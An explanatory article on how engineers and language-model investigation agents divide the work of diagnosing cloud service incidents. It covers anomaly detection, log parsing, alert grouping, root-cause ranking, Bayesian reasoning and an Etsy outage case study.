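# Dividing Cloud Incident Investigation Between Engineers and AI Agents

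## What happens when a cloud service fails, and who investigates?

Incident investigation is the work of finding out why an online service is malfunctioning and how to fix it. The service is usually a cloud service, meaning software that runs on shared machines in data centers and that people use over a network, such as a shop's checkout or an email system. Engineers used to do nearly all of the investigating themselves, after monitoring software alerted them to a problem. Now they often work with an investigation agent, a system built on a language model that chooses its own queries, reads the results and proposes causes. The engineer working with the agent is normally the person on call, whose turn it is to respond when something breaks, at any hour.

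An incident is a period in which a service misses its performance targets or is at credible risk of missing them. Engineers call these targets service-level objectives, and one can be as simple as "99% of payments finish within a second". A server crash may not count as an incident if other servers take over the work.

### Why the trouble shows up somewhere else

Many large services once ran as a single program. Today they more often consist of dozens or hundreds of small programs, called microservices, which separate teams write and release on their own schedules. Pressing a "buy" button sets off a chain of calls from one microservice to another. When the button hangs, the cause may be the code right behind it, but *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible causes: a service further down the chain, a recent release, a decision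 about which machine runs what, a network rule, or the way services retry failed calls.

When a service responds slowly, the services that call it slow down too, because they hold memory and a worker thread for each unfinished request. As these requests pile up, the slowdown spreads to the callers' own callers. Retries make this much worse. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, explains that if three layers of software above an overloaded database each try a failing call four times, a single user action can hit the database 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times.

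The same chapter describes a longer chain of causes. A frontend (the part that takes users' requests) has badly tuned settings for garbage collection, the routine by which a running program frees memory it no longer needs. Under heavy load, garbage collection uses up the processor. Requests take longer, so more of them are open at once, and they occupy memory that the frontend would otherwise use for its cache, a store of recent results. With a smaller cache, the frontend sends more requests to the backend, which runs out of capacity. The visible failure is in the backend, but the cause is a frontend setting. Google considers it unlikely that anyone will work out a chain like this in full during the outage, particularly when different teams own the frontend and the backend.

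Whether a problem is a symptom or a cause depends on which part of the system an engineer looks after. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* gives the example of slow database reads, which are a symptom to the engineer who looks after the database and a cause to the engineer who looks after the website that uses it.

### What there is to look at

Investigators, human or machine, work from telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself, because they can't watch the services directly. Metrics are numbers over time, such as requests per second or memory in use. Logs are text records of what a program did, and a trace is the path of one request through all the services it touched. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* recommends starting with metrics, using logs to find out exactly what a process was doing at a given moment, and using traces to understand how the components work together.

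Change records, which list who released or reconfigured what and when, are another source and often the quickest. A working system tends to keep working until something acts on it, so Google suggests asking what acted on it last and marking the start and end of each release on the graph of error rates.

All of this evidence is imperfect. Tracing tools usually keep only a sample of requests, clocks on different machines differ, and sometimes nobody instrumented the relevant part of the system. If a website's measurements show slow responses from its database, either the database or the network between them may be slow, and investigators can't tell which without a measurement from the database's side.

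An alert is a notification meant for a person to read, and a page is an urgent alert that interrupts whoever is on call. Engineers learn of serious incidents mostly through monitoring, and otherwise through customer reports. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) reviewed 156 high-severity incidents from three months of a Microsoft service that runs AI models, and found that about 74% were detected automatically.

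### A payment service runs out of memory

Zhao and colleagues describe a small invented case that contains most of the difficulties. A team releases a new version of a payment service. The new version keeps objects in a cache with no size limit, so memory fills up. Garbage collection has more and more to do, and the program stalls while it runs, which slows payment calls. The checkout service, which makes those calls, times out and retries, adding traffic to a service that already cannot keep up. Latency, the time a request takes, rises past its target and triggers an alert.

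*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three links in such a chain. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the service users receive departs from what it should be. Here the fault is the cache without a limit, the error is a memory full of unneeded objects, and the failure is payments that take too long. The distinction matters because a fault can lie dormant, as this one does just after the release, and many errors never cause a failure. A symptom is whatever an observer can see of the error, here the latency alert, and impact is the harm to users or the business, here abandoned orders.

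The work of handling the incident falls into six stages, which Zhao and colleagues define by what each one produces.

| Stage | What it produces | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A judgment that behavior is abnormal, since when, and how badly | Latency is over its target |
| Triage | Related alerts grouped into one incident, with an owner | Alerts from checkout and payment go together, to the payments team |
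| Localize | A ranking of the places most likely to contain the cause | The payment service's new release comes first, ahead of checkout |
| Diagnose | An account of the mechanism, with evidence | Unlimited cache, memory growth, stalls, retries |
| Mitigate | A step that restores the service | Return to the previous release |
| Learn | A better test, monitor or written procedure | A test that runs long enough to show memory growing |

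Real incidents do not follow the order of the table. In a major outage, Google tells its engineers to resist the instinct to look for the cause and first get the service working as well as possible, by sending traffic elsewhere or switching parts off. Google compares this to how novice pilots are taught to fly the airplane first in an emergency and troubleshoot second. Mitigating the outage first changes the evidence available for diagnosing it later.

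Restarting the payment service shows how this can mislead. A restart empties the memory, the stalls stop, and latency drops, so the incident looks finished on the graph. But the same release is still running with the same cache, so memory starts to climb again at once and the alert eventually returns. Unless someone saved a copy of the memory first, the restart may also have destroyed the best evidence, which was the objects that should have been cleared from it. Even so, Google lists a program stuck in garbage collection as one of the cases where restarting can help, but warns engineers to identify the source of the trouble first and make sure they aren't just shifting the load onto other servers.

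Going back to the previous release removes the fault but may not end the incident, because overload can outlast whatever triggered it. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and its servers start crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of the servers are still healthy, Google calculates that traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can recover, so cutting it to 9,000 would not be enough. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) examined 22 of these self-sustaining failures at 11 organizations and found that retries sustained more than half of them. The payments team might therefore have to undo the release and also turn customers away for a while. By then the release is no longer keeping the service down, so "the cause" is a little hard to identify.

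### The dispute over "root cause"

Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated causal chain on which someone could have acted. Google defines it as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event won't happen again in the same way. Both are practical definitions for people who have to fix something, and both allow an incident to have several root causes. Under either definition, the payment release is a root cause.

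Richard Cook, a physician who wrote about accidents in medicine and other hazardous work, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that it is "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. He observes that hazardous systems have many layers of defense, which mostly work, but also always contain flaws too small to do much harm alone. An accident happens when several of these flaws combine, each of them necessary but not sufficient on its own. In his view, singling out one flaw afterwards satisfies a social need to blame something specific and has little to do with how the failure came about.

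John Allspaw applied the argument to web outages in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a post on his operations blog, Kitchen Soap. He criticized the "Five Whys" in particular, a method in which investigators ask why something happened, then why *that* happened, and so on back to an origin. The method assumes that each step has one sufficient cause, so it produces a single chain of causes. Allspaw did think it could help an organization start asking questions. He argued that single causes remain popular because managers want a quick answer and sometimes a culprit, engineers want an uncomfortable inquiry to be over, and the real story is too complicated to hold in one's head.

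The payment case fits this view. Without the retries, payments would have slowed down, but perhaps not enough to miss the target. With a bounded cache, the retry policy might have caused no harm for years. A longer test before release would have caught the memory growth. One reader of Allspaw's post said colleagues usually reply that if doing X would have prevented the outage, then X is the root cause. The reader answered that an action sufficient to prevent a disaster is different from a single cause of it, and most of the dispute seems to be about that distinction. Another reader complained, fairly, that the advice was abstract and mostly about what to avoid. An engineer in the middle of an outage needs only one condition that can be removed quickly. Despite Cook's objection, "root cause" is still useful for deciding where to act, but not for claiming that an outage had only one cause.

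Studies of real outages support Cook on the number of causes behind a failure. In 45% of the cases that Huang and colleagues collected, more than one event had set off the failure. (They searched public reports for one severe type of failure, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday incidents.) They trace such failures to ordinary efficiency measures. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second will support 3,000 if a cache in front of it handles nine out of ten, but if the cache fails, the database gets ten times the load it can handle, and no single bug explains the overload. Google has moved some way in the same direction. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, devote a chapter to safety engineering that opens with major outages in which no component fails. Through USENIX, a computing association, Google's reliability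 engineers have also described how they adopted an accident model from systems theory.

An agent asked to name *the* root cause therefore has to choose among several contributing causes, even though the question implies there is only one. People make this choice by convention. Ranganathan and colleagues sorted each of their 156 incidents into one of four categories of cause, and where several factors had contributed, they used the one that came first in the written summary. When engineers relabeled a sample of 31, about 90% of the labels matched. The rule was applied consistently, but its result depends on the order in which somebody wrote things down. A summary of the payment incident that began with the retries could put it in a different category. Anyone who scores an agent against such labels will sometimes mark it wrong for naming a condition that did contribute.

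The component with the most visible symptoms may also not be the one at fault. In the payment case, checkout's many retries may make it look worse than the service that started the failure. Zhao and colleagues want an agent to produce a record of the investigation that includes observed facts with their source and time window, inferences with their uncertainty, and proposed checks that would separate one hypothesis, or candidate explanation, from its rivals. Naming a single suspect can still be useful if nobody treats it as a conclusion. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes one of the company's own tools, which gives the engineer a single credible lead and the steps for verifying it.

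### From thresholds to agents

The oldest form of automation in incident investigation is the threshold alert. An engineer writes a rule, such as paging someone when latency stays above two seconds for five minutes, and software applies it. Google long preferred such rules and avoided "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds or detect causes automatically. Researchers still built such systems. Statistical detectors learn normal behavior from past telemetry and score departures from it, and later versions added a map of which service calls which to trace a disturbance back toward its origin. Most of them put every incident through the same fixed sequence of steps. They can also flag unusual behavior when nothing is broken. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can easily pass for a failure.

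An investigation agent chooses each step based on what the last one found. It may fetch traces after finding high latency, check recent releases if several possible causes remain, and hand over to a person when it runs out of evidence. One of Google's systems intercepts an alert before the engineer sees it, spends about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs, change records and dependency maps in parallel, and attaches its findings with links to the sources. It has read-only access. A second system also proposes repairs, which an engineer must approve for critical operations, and carries them out alone in minor incidents. This gives it more autonomy than most published systems have. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, classifying each by what it had done in its evaluation. Fourteen only gave advice, six ran their own investigations without permission to change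 anything, and two could alter the running service within narrow limits.

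## How does software detect anomalies and gather evidence?

A busy service produces far too much raw telemetry for an investigation agent to read, so simpler software, most of it statistical, usually picks out whatever looks unusual first. The agent starts from that selection and finds anything left out only if it queries for it.

### Metrics and the three-sigma rule

A common test for a metric uses its mean and standard deviation from a period when the service was healthy. The standard deviation (written σ, sigma) measures how far values usually stray from the mean. Software then flags any new value more than three standard deviations above the mean. If response times average 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10, the software flags any above 130.

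Pham (2026) points out in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* that the rule assumes healthy values follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, a healthy reading lands above the threshold 0.135% of the time, or about once in 740 readings. A large service may have 10,000 metrics, and checking each of them once a minute gives 10,000 × 0.00135 = 13.5 false alarms a minute, or more than 19,000 a day.

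Reducing false alarms to one a day would require a threshold of about 5.3 standard deviations, which would miss a real fault that raises a metric by four. Software can also wait for several abnormal readings in a row before raising an alarm, but this helps less than it should because a metric that is high by chance in one minute is often still high in the next. Nightly backups and lunchtime traffic also give real metrics more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so 13.5 false alarms is probably an underestimate.

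Pham tested the rule on three demonstration systems: two online shops and a train-ticket site with 64 services. He caused 100 faults in each system, such as memory leaks and network delays. The rule caught every fault, but only 50% to 56% of its alarms were real. If the test had as many healthy periods as faulty ones, as the design suggests, then 50% means that the rule also raised an alarm in every healthy period. Pham's own detector, BARO, monitors only latency and errors and looks for a change in how several metrics behave together. Between 60% and 69% of its alarms were real.

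Outliers can also hide anomalies by raising the detection threshold. In an invented set of ten response times, nine are between 98 and 102 milliseconds and one is 1,000. The outlier raises the mean from 100 to 190 and the standard deviation from about 1 to 270, so the three-sigma threshold rises from about 103 milliseconds to about 1,000, and a reading of 900 would pass as normal. The median (the middle value) is still 100, and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) is only 2. BARO therefore scores each reading by its distance from the median divided by the interquartile range, which gives a reading of 900 a score of 400.

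This matters most when software gets the start time of a failure wrong, because some of the faulty readings then end up in the "healthy" sample. Pham moved the assumed start of each failure by one minute and tested how well several methods ranked the likely causes. For processor overload on the ticket site, the score for a ranking based on the mean and standard deviation fell from 0.81 to 0.03, where 1 means the faulty service always came first. BARO's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.81.

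Averages can also hide a fault. Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* describes a feature flag (a switch that turns new code on for some users) that the company began rolling out around the end of October 2025. The flag made two operations much slower for some customers and had little or no effect on the rest, so the overall metrics barely moved. Atlassian caught the problem because its software also monitored customers separately, and 20 of the biggest showed the slowdown. Monitoring customers separately multiplies the number of metrics, which leads to more false alarms.

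Some newer systems rely less on the rule. The agent in *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) uses it only during an incident, to pick out metrics worth reading, since most metrics stay flat even then. A false alarm adds a little to the agent's reading time but doesn't wake anyone up.

### Logs and templates

Software has to turn log text into something it can count. A widely used tool called Drain does this by separating the fixed wording of a message from the parts that vary. Suppose the payment service writes these two lines:

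- Charge for order 8841 took 212 ms
- Charge for order 8842 took 2190 ms

Drain splits each line into words and sends it down a shallow tree, sorting first by the number of words and then by the opening words. Each branch ends in a short list of groups, so Drain compares a new line with only those few. *System Log Parsing* (2022), a survey of such tools, explains that the line joins the group it matches best, word by word. Here five of the seven words match, so Drain groups the lines and replaces the two differing words with wildcards, giving the template "Charge for order `<*>` took `<*>` ms". A line that matches no group closely enough starts a new one.

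The log parser Drain processes lines as they arrive and needs no labeled examples. In *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing* (2018), its developers found it the most accurate parser on all 11 log collections they tried. Later tools build on Drain. *SCOPE* (2026), for example, reads each line from both ends, which should help when the variable part comes first.

Once the lines are templates, software can flag a template that is new or suddenly frequent. For *MicroRCA-Agent*, an entry in a Chinese competition for diagnosing faults, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained Drain on log records containing the word "error" and obtained 156 templates. For each container, the isolated environment in which a copy of a service runs, their software keeps one example of each template and a count. A language model can then read one example of a shop frontend's failure to retrieve a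 product, with a count of 81 for that container, instead of 81 nearly identical lines.

Both steps lose information. Filtering on "error" would discard the two payment lines above, since neither contains the word. The template would also hide their most useful fact, that the second charge took ten times as long as the first.

### Traces and isolation forests

A trace records how long each call between services took. To find unusual calls, Tang and colleagues use an isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate one value from the others. Suppose calls from checkout to payment take between 40 and 60 milliseconds, except for one that takes 900. The software picks a random cutting point between 40 and 900. There is about a 98% chance (840/860) that this point falls between 60 and 900, which separates the slow call from all the others in one cut. Separating a call of 51 milliseconds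 from its neighbors takes many more cuts. The software repeats this with many sets of random cuts, called trees, and treats values that need few cuts on average as anomalies.

Tang and colleagues train a separate 100-tree detector for each combination of caller, called service and operation, because 900 milliseconds may be normal for a large report but far too slow for a login. They average call durations over 30 seconds to smooth out single slow calls. They have no guaranteed sample of healthy behavior, so they train on the 40 minutes after past faults ended and assume the system had recovered.

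They also have to set the share of the training data that the method treats as abnormal, and they chose 1%. At that setting, a detector will also flag about 1% of ordinary periods, or about 29 a day for each kind of call if the periods are 30 seconds long and back to back. The software skips any kind of call that it did not see in training. This gap matters because a new release may well introduce new calls, and new releases are among the first things an investigator wants to check. The software partly covers the gap with a simpler check that needs no training, which reads the status code of every call and reports those that failed outright.

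### Grouping alerts

A single fault can set off correct alerts in every service that depends on the faulty one, so software tries to group the alerts that belong to the same incident. Zhao and colleagues describe one system, COLA, that groups alerts by how often they occur together and uses a language model to settle the doubtful cases. They warn that grouping mistakes hide useful evidence and delay finding an owner for the incident. For example, if the software splits checkout and payment alerts from the same fault into separate incidents, two teams may each investigate half of the problem.

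Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, describes its method in CNCF's *The problem* (2026), a post on the site of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Separate detectors watch metrics, logs and traces and report every anomaly in the same format, with a time, a service and a severity. The system groups anomalies that occur within about five minutes of each other. It then scores how tightly each group clusters in time, by taking the average over all pairs of anomalies of

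exp(−|tᵢ − tⱼ| / τ),

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the two times and τ is a constant that the engineers choose. In Atlassian's example, a database starts failing at 15:24:00, the service that calls it times out at 15:24:30, and the website shows errors at 15:25:00. If τ is 60 seconds (an invented value), the group scores 0.53. Three anomalies spread evenly over five minutes would score 0.06.

The same chain of failures often repeats every few seconds. Atlassian's system detects the repeated order of services and reports, for example, one pattern that occurred 47 times. An earlier version would have produced 47 identical theories.

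### Ranking the suspects

A group of alerts still doesn't show where the trouble started, and the service with the most extreme readings is often not the source. Besides the retries that make checkout look worse than payment, the scoring can mislead because it measures each service against its own usual variation. Suppose checkout normally varies by 5 milliseconds and payment by 50. If payment slows by 200 milliseconds and this slows checkout by 100, payment is 4 standard deviations from normal and checkout is 20.

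Atlassian's system starts from the most anomalous service, which it assumes is where the incident affects users. It then searches the service dependency graph, a map of which service calls which. Atlassian builds the graph from recorded traces, so it reflects actual calls between services. The system searches only the part involved in the incident, typically tens of services out of hundreds. If service A calls service B, both are behaving abnormally, and B's trouble began first, the system treats B as the more likely origin.

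The system scores each path through the map by averaging the severity of the anomalies along it, weighted by how strongly the services depend on each other. It lowers the score for anomalies that are far apart in time. It then combines the path score with the clustering score, ranks the candidates and writes a short explanation for the best ones. In the sample explanation, the payment service's error rate rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, and then checkout's slowest responses go from 340 to 2,100 milliseconds. The system names payment, with a "confidence" of 0.87, because it changed before checkout did, even though checkout changed more.

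Atlassian's 87% figure is a weighted sum of two scores, and the formula doesn't ensure that suggestions with that score are right 87% of the time. Atlassian does record whether engineers accept each suggestion and uses their answers to adjust the weights. The CNCF post includes no accuracy figures.

The ranking can also be wrong if the service where the problem started isn't the first to look abnormal. A slow memory leak in the payment service may stay under that service's loose threshold for several minutes, while checkout, which has a tighter threshold, triggers an alert. The ranking also assumes that problems spread from a service to its callers. They usually do, but overload spreads from a caller to the services it calls, as in Google's example of a badly tuned frontend that overwhelms its backend. A search that starts at the backend and follows only the services it calls will never reach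 the frontend.

Atlassian's system runs once per incident and, so far, points to a service without identifying what changed in it. The company plans to add releases and feature flags to the evidence, and to let a language model request more data.

### What causal graphs assume

Some methods don't use a map of calls and try to infer from the metrics alone which metrics influence others. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by linking every pair of metrics, then removes the link between any two that are unrelated when some other metric is held constant. It then uses a set of rules to decide the direction of the remaining links. A second program searches the resulting graph for the most likely origin of the failure.

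The PC algorithm assumes that there is no hidden common cause. If payment and search run on the same overheated machine and nobody measures the machine, both services slow down together and the algorithm links them as if one were affecting the other. LiNGAM, another method that Pham tested, makes the same assumption and also requires that influence never runs in a circle. Retries break that requirement because a slow payment service causes retries, which slow it further. Zhao and colleagues add that such methods may assume a stable layout of services and a known delay before trouble spreads. They recommend treating causal graphs as starting points whose assumptions people can inspect.

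The results on larger systems are poor. Pham compared 21 ranking methods, and on the ticket site, which has 212 metrics, the PC algorithm combined with a standard ranking method scored between 0.07 and 0.15, while random guessing scored between 0.06 and 0.08. BARO, which builds no graph and ranks metrics by how far each moved from its median, scored between 0.66 and 0.96 when it had the exact start time. It ran in a hundredth of a second, compared with two minutes for the PC method. Pham invented BARO and chose the tests, so its scores warrant some caution, but a plain three-sigma ranking, which he did not invent, did almost as well under the same conditions.

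### Log-Insight: comparing failures with successes

Log-Insight, a system in use at the Chinese technology company Huawei, looks for features that failed requests share and successful ones lack. Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Log-Insight* that half an hour of logs from an incident can exceed two million lines, or about 1.2 billion characters. The language model they use accepts only 46,000 characters at a time, so the logs have to be shortened first.

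The software takes a random sample of 10,000 lines to learn what the logs look like. It draws a second sample weighted toward errors and spread across different kinds of message, so that frequent messages do not crowd out rare ones. Engineers write rules that specify which codes mean failure. A version of the log parser Drain groups the messages, and another step removes fields such as request identifiers, which differ on every line and so are of little use for finding patterns.

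For each value of every remaining field, such as a machine's address or an app's version number, the software calculates the share of error logs and the share of success logs that contain it. It divides the first share by the second to get the skew ratio, and reports the value if it appears in more than 1% of error logs and has a skew ratio above 3. In the published example, the machine address 10.140.111.13 appears in 15.3% of error logs and 0.0% of success logs, so its skew ratio is infinite. One version of the client app appears in 26.5% of error logs and no success logs.

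Figures like these are strong evidence that something is wrong with that machine, because every request it logged in the sample failed. They are weaker evidence about the incident as a whole, since nearly 85% of the errors occurred elsewhere. The language model turns the statistics into a ranked list of explanations, and it described the app version as "responsible for" 26.5% of errors. But the comparison shows only that the version and the errors occurred together. The customers with that version may all have been connecting to the same broken machines.

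Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues tested the system on 11 past incidents, running it ten times on each because both the sampling and the language model vary from run to run. They gave a run 1 point if the true cause came first in its list, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and nothing if it was missing. The average score was 0.790. The true cause was among the top three in over 90% of runs and missing from 4 of the 110. A run took 27 seconds on average.

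On three of the incidents they also tried simpler methods with the same language model:

| What the language model received | Average score | Log with 1,325 rows | Log with 3.54 million rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of raw lines | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Drain templates without the comparison | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Log-Insight's full summary | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The statistics made little difference on a small log but a large difference on a huge one, as one would expect if the language model's main difficulty was finding the relevant lines.

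Two of the four complete misses came from a log with 398 columns, whose descriptions used up the space meant for the comparison. In the other two, the software found the right signal and passed it to the language model, but the model ranked a more interesting explanation higher. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues are now testing a second model that checks the ranking against the statistics.

The evaluation covered only eleven incidents at one company. A language model did most of the scoring, although a person who rescored a fifth of the runs agreed with it more than 90% of the time. Huawei has released neither the logs nor the code. If a fault slows every request but none fail, there may be no skew to find, and Log-Insight would not flag the payment service until calls began to time out.

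Each report has a section called Forensic Evidence, which lists the message templates and exact percentages behind every explanation. Engineers were reluctant at first to act on a machine-written summary during an outage. According to Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues, they changed their minds because they could check a percentage against the log database themselves in under 30 seconds. Engineers who already believed the conclusion still used the section to get a sense of the incident and decide what to look at next. These findings come from informal feedback to the team that built the tool, with no count of how many engineers said so or how often they checked.

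### The agent's loop

The methods described so far follow a fixed procedure. An investigation agent adds a loop. It keeps several hypotheses, chooses a query that should distinguish between them, reads the result, reassesses each hypothesis, and then continues, stops or hands the case to a person. Zhao and colleagues want the agent to record the evidence for and against every hypothesis, so that an early plausible idea does not determine all the later queries.

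The payment service can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. Checkout is slow, and the agent considers three hypotheses, with its estimated probability for each: the new payment release is faulty (40%), the database behind payment is slow (30%), or customer traffic has surged (30%). The new release has reached half of the machines.

| Query | Result (invented) | New release | Slow database | Customer surge |
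|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Are customers placing more orders? | Orders steady at 200 a second, but calls to payment up from 200 to 520 | 56% | 42% | 2% |
| How long does payment wait for its database? | 12 milliseconds, as yesterday | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| Is payment slow on both versions? | New version 1,900 milliseconds, old version 150 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

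The percentages come from Bayes' rule. For the first query, suppose that steady orders are 90% likely if the release or the database is at fault and 5% likely in a surge. Multiplying each starting figure by its likelihood gives 0.36, 0.27 and 0.015, and dividing each product by their total, 0.645, gives the second row. The third row uses likelihoods of 90%, 5% and 50%, and the fourth uses 80%, 5% and 5%.

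A query helps only if the hypotheses predict different results. The agent could have searched checkout's logs for timeouts and found thousands, but all three hypotheses predict timeouts, so the percentages would not have changed. Elastic, which sells log-search software, published a demonstration of a more useful query. A release had gone out in the same minute an incident began, so it was an obvious possible cause. The agent in the demonstration compared the two versions and found that requests failed 27.2% of the time on the new one and 28.2% on the old one, so it ruled out the release.

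Most agents built on language models express their hypotheses in words and don't do this arithmetic. Even when an agent does, "over 99%" means only that the release is much more likely than the two alternatives on the list. If the true cause is something the agent never considered, such as a faulty network switch that serves only the machines with the new version, the figure is not evidence that the release is at fault.

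The agent has now identified the faulty release, but not what is wrong with it. Finding the overgrown cache would require a copy of the program's memory, which an agent with read-only access can't make. Making the copy can also freeze the program for a while. The agent should therefore hand over to the engineer, with the three results and a reminder to save the memory before anyone restarts the service.

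PRAXIS (Cui, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), an agent from IBM and the University of Illinois, organizes the loop as a queue of services. A language model first chooses up to five suspects from the alerts and failed traces. The agent examines each service's telemetry and program code and labels the service a primary failure, only a symptom, or unrelated. It then adds that service's dependencies to the queue, plus up to three more services that the language model suggests, and continues until the queue is empty.

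Reading the code helps an agent when telemetry is missing. In one test case, a failing database returned empty answers to a shop's recommendation service, which kept retrying without logging anything. The only sign was an alert about slow recommendations. The agent found the retry loop in the code, determined that an unresponsive database would trigger it, and then found the database's storage failure. How often agents get this far varies widely.

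### What no reasoning can recover

The agent in the PRAXIS case succeeded because the database's failure had left a record, which the agent found once it knew where to look. Often there is no record. Pham lists the usual gaps in tracing: new services that nobody has had time to instrument, closed-source components, and services run by other companies. He removed traces from a growing share of services on the ticket site and measured how well another of his methods, TORAI, ranked the suspected causes. Its score fell from 0.89 with full tracing to about 0.72 when 70% of the services had no traces. With no traces at all, the score recovered to 0.83 because TORAI then relied on metrics and logs alone. Pham attributes the drop to noise from incomplete traces, so partial tracing may be worse than no tracing.

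Sampling leaves gaps even when the instruments work. If a company keeps 1% of its traces and a fault affects 20 requests, the chance that it kept none of those 20 traces is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Log-Insight's first sample takes 10,000 lines, so an error that occurs 100 times in a log of 3.54 million lines has about a 75% chance of being missing from it. The second sample is meant to catch such errors, but Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that luck may still determine whether messages making up less than 0.1% of the log are included.

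Inaccurate clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. In Atlassian's example, the database fails 30 seconds before the service that calls it. If the database's clock is 40 seconds fast, its first error is stamped 15:24:40, ten seconds *after* the service's first timeout, and a rule that treats the earliest failure as the cause will wrongly select the service. Tang and colleagues convert all their timestamps to a common format precise to a billionth of a second. This makes records easy to compare, but it doesn't correct timestamps from a clock that was wrong.

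A language model given such records can still write a fluent explanation, and a more capable model will write a more convincing one from the same faulty data. Zhao and colleagues think an honest agent in this position can only ask for another measurement, such as a timing taken from the database's side, or report that the evidence is not enough to choose between the remaining hypotheses.

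## How do engineers reason their way to a cause?

Engineers work from the same incomplete telemetry as an agent. At their best, they also follow much the same loop, asking what rival hypotheses predict and looking for an observation that would distinguish between them. This can take only minutes. In an outage described by ACM Queue, a computing magazine, the responders proposed eight hypotheses and ruled out five in under seven minutes.

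### Odds and evidence

Suppose a photo-sharing site starts rejecting uploads. The engineer on call suspects that morning's release and thinks it three times as likely as the main rival, a failing storage system. The odds are therefore 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, which produced the agent's percentages in the payment example, is simpler to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the release is at fault ÷ probability if storage is at fault)

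The engineer searches the logs and finds thousands of failed uploads. These are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Next the engineer compares machines. The release has reached only half of them, and nearly all the failures come from that half. If this pattern has a probability of 0.8 when the release is at fault and 0.1 when storage is, the fraction is 8 and the odds rise to 24 to 1, a probability of about 96% that the release is at fault. This is discriminating evidence, an observation much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals.

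The comparison was worth making because a different result could have changed the conclusion. If the failures had been spread evenly across all the machines, the probability of that pattern might have been 0.2 under the other cause and 0.9 under storage. The odds would then have fallen to 2 to 3, making storage the more likely cause.

These numbers are invented, and hardly any on-call engineers write such numbers down. The rule still helps explain some common mistakes, such as counting the same evidence twice. If a second dashboard draws its graph from the same logs, its spike adds no new evidence, but an engineer who multiplies by 8 again will wrongly raise the odds to 192 to 1.

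Another mistake is to forget how often a suspicious sign appears on ordinary days. Lorin Hochstein, a working reliability engineer, points out in his open letter *Dear researchers* (2026) that a healthy system's error rate is never zero, so an error seen during an incident may have nothing to do with it. His example is an April 2026 outage at the social network Bluesky. An engineer saw heavy loss of data between a cloud provider and the company's data center, and blamed an outside provider on the status page. The loss was real but had not caused the outage.

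Hochstein also explains why engineers act on much weaker evidence during an incident than they would accept when fixing a bug without time pressure. If the odds are 3 to 1 that a release caused the incident, undoing it usually does little harm even if the guess is wrong, and the result gives them more evidence. Sometimes a partial explanation is enough to restore service. Bluesky's engineers worked out that a flood of internal connections had used up the available network ports, so they spread the connections over many local addresses. This restored the service before they knew where the flood came from.

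### An outage at Etsy

In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, his master's thesis at Lund University, Allspaw (2015) studied how eight engineers reasoned during an outage at the online marketplace Etsy. The outage happened on December 4, 2014, during the holiday shopping season. Allspaw used process tracing, which reconstructs what each person saw, thought and did as events unfolded. He compared the engineers' chat transcripts, records of which dashboards they viewed, alerts, and the times of code changes. He also interviewed the engineers, using cues to help them recall their thinking.

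A blog summary of the thesis, also called *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the timeline. At 1:06 p.m., people began reporting that Etsy's homepage was showing everyone the same trending items instead of a personal selection. At 1:18, the engineers noticed that a request that filled the page's sidebar had become much slower. By 1:32, they had narrowed the errors to requests about one closed shop.

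The team had been considering the part of the sidebar that displays a featured shop. At 1:36 they discovered that a post on Etsy's blog linked to the closed shop, and they began to suspect the part that displays blog posts instead. Either part could explain errors about one shop, but the link in the post fitted only the blog explanation. They took the post down, and between 2:00 and 2:15 they turned the sidebar back on without the blog. A single closed shop could do this much damage because the error responses bypassed the cache, so every page load sent a full new request.

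Allspaw identified four rules of thumb in what the engineers did:

- Look first for a recent software change that coincides with the trouble.
- If there isn't one, widen the search to anything that might have contributed.
- Choose the direction that comes to mind most easily, because the symptoms resemble either a recent event or an old one that was hard to diagnose.
- Before changing the live system, rely on a colleague's review more than on automated tests.

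The team twice released changes without waiting for the automated tests to finish. They discussed five hypotheses, and each time someone voiced one, they searched for evidence that could confirm or refute it. Allspaw calls this abductive reasoning, starting from the observations and looking for the simplest and most likely explanation.

The first and third rules are quick ways to set the starting odds. The first matches Google's advice to ask what last acted on a system. The third is riskier because the explanation that comes to mind most easily may be memorable rather than common.

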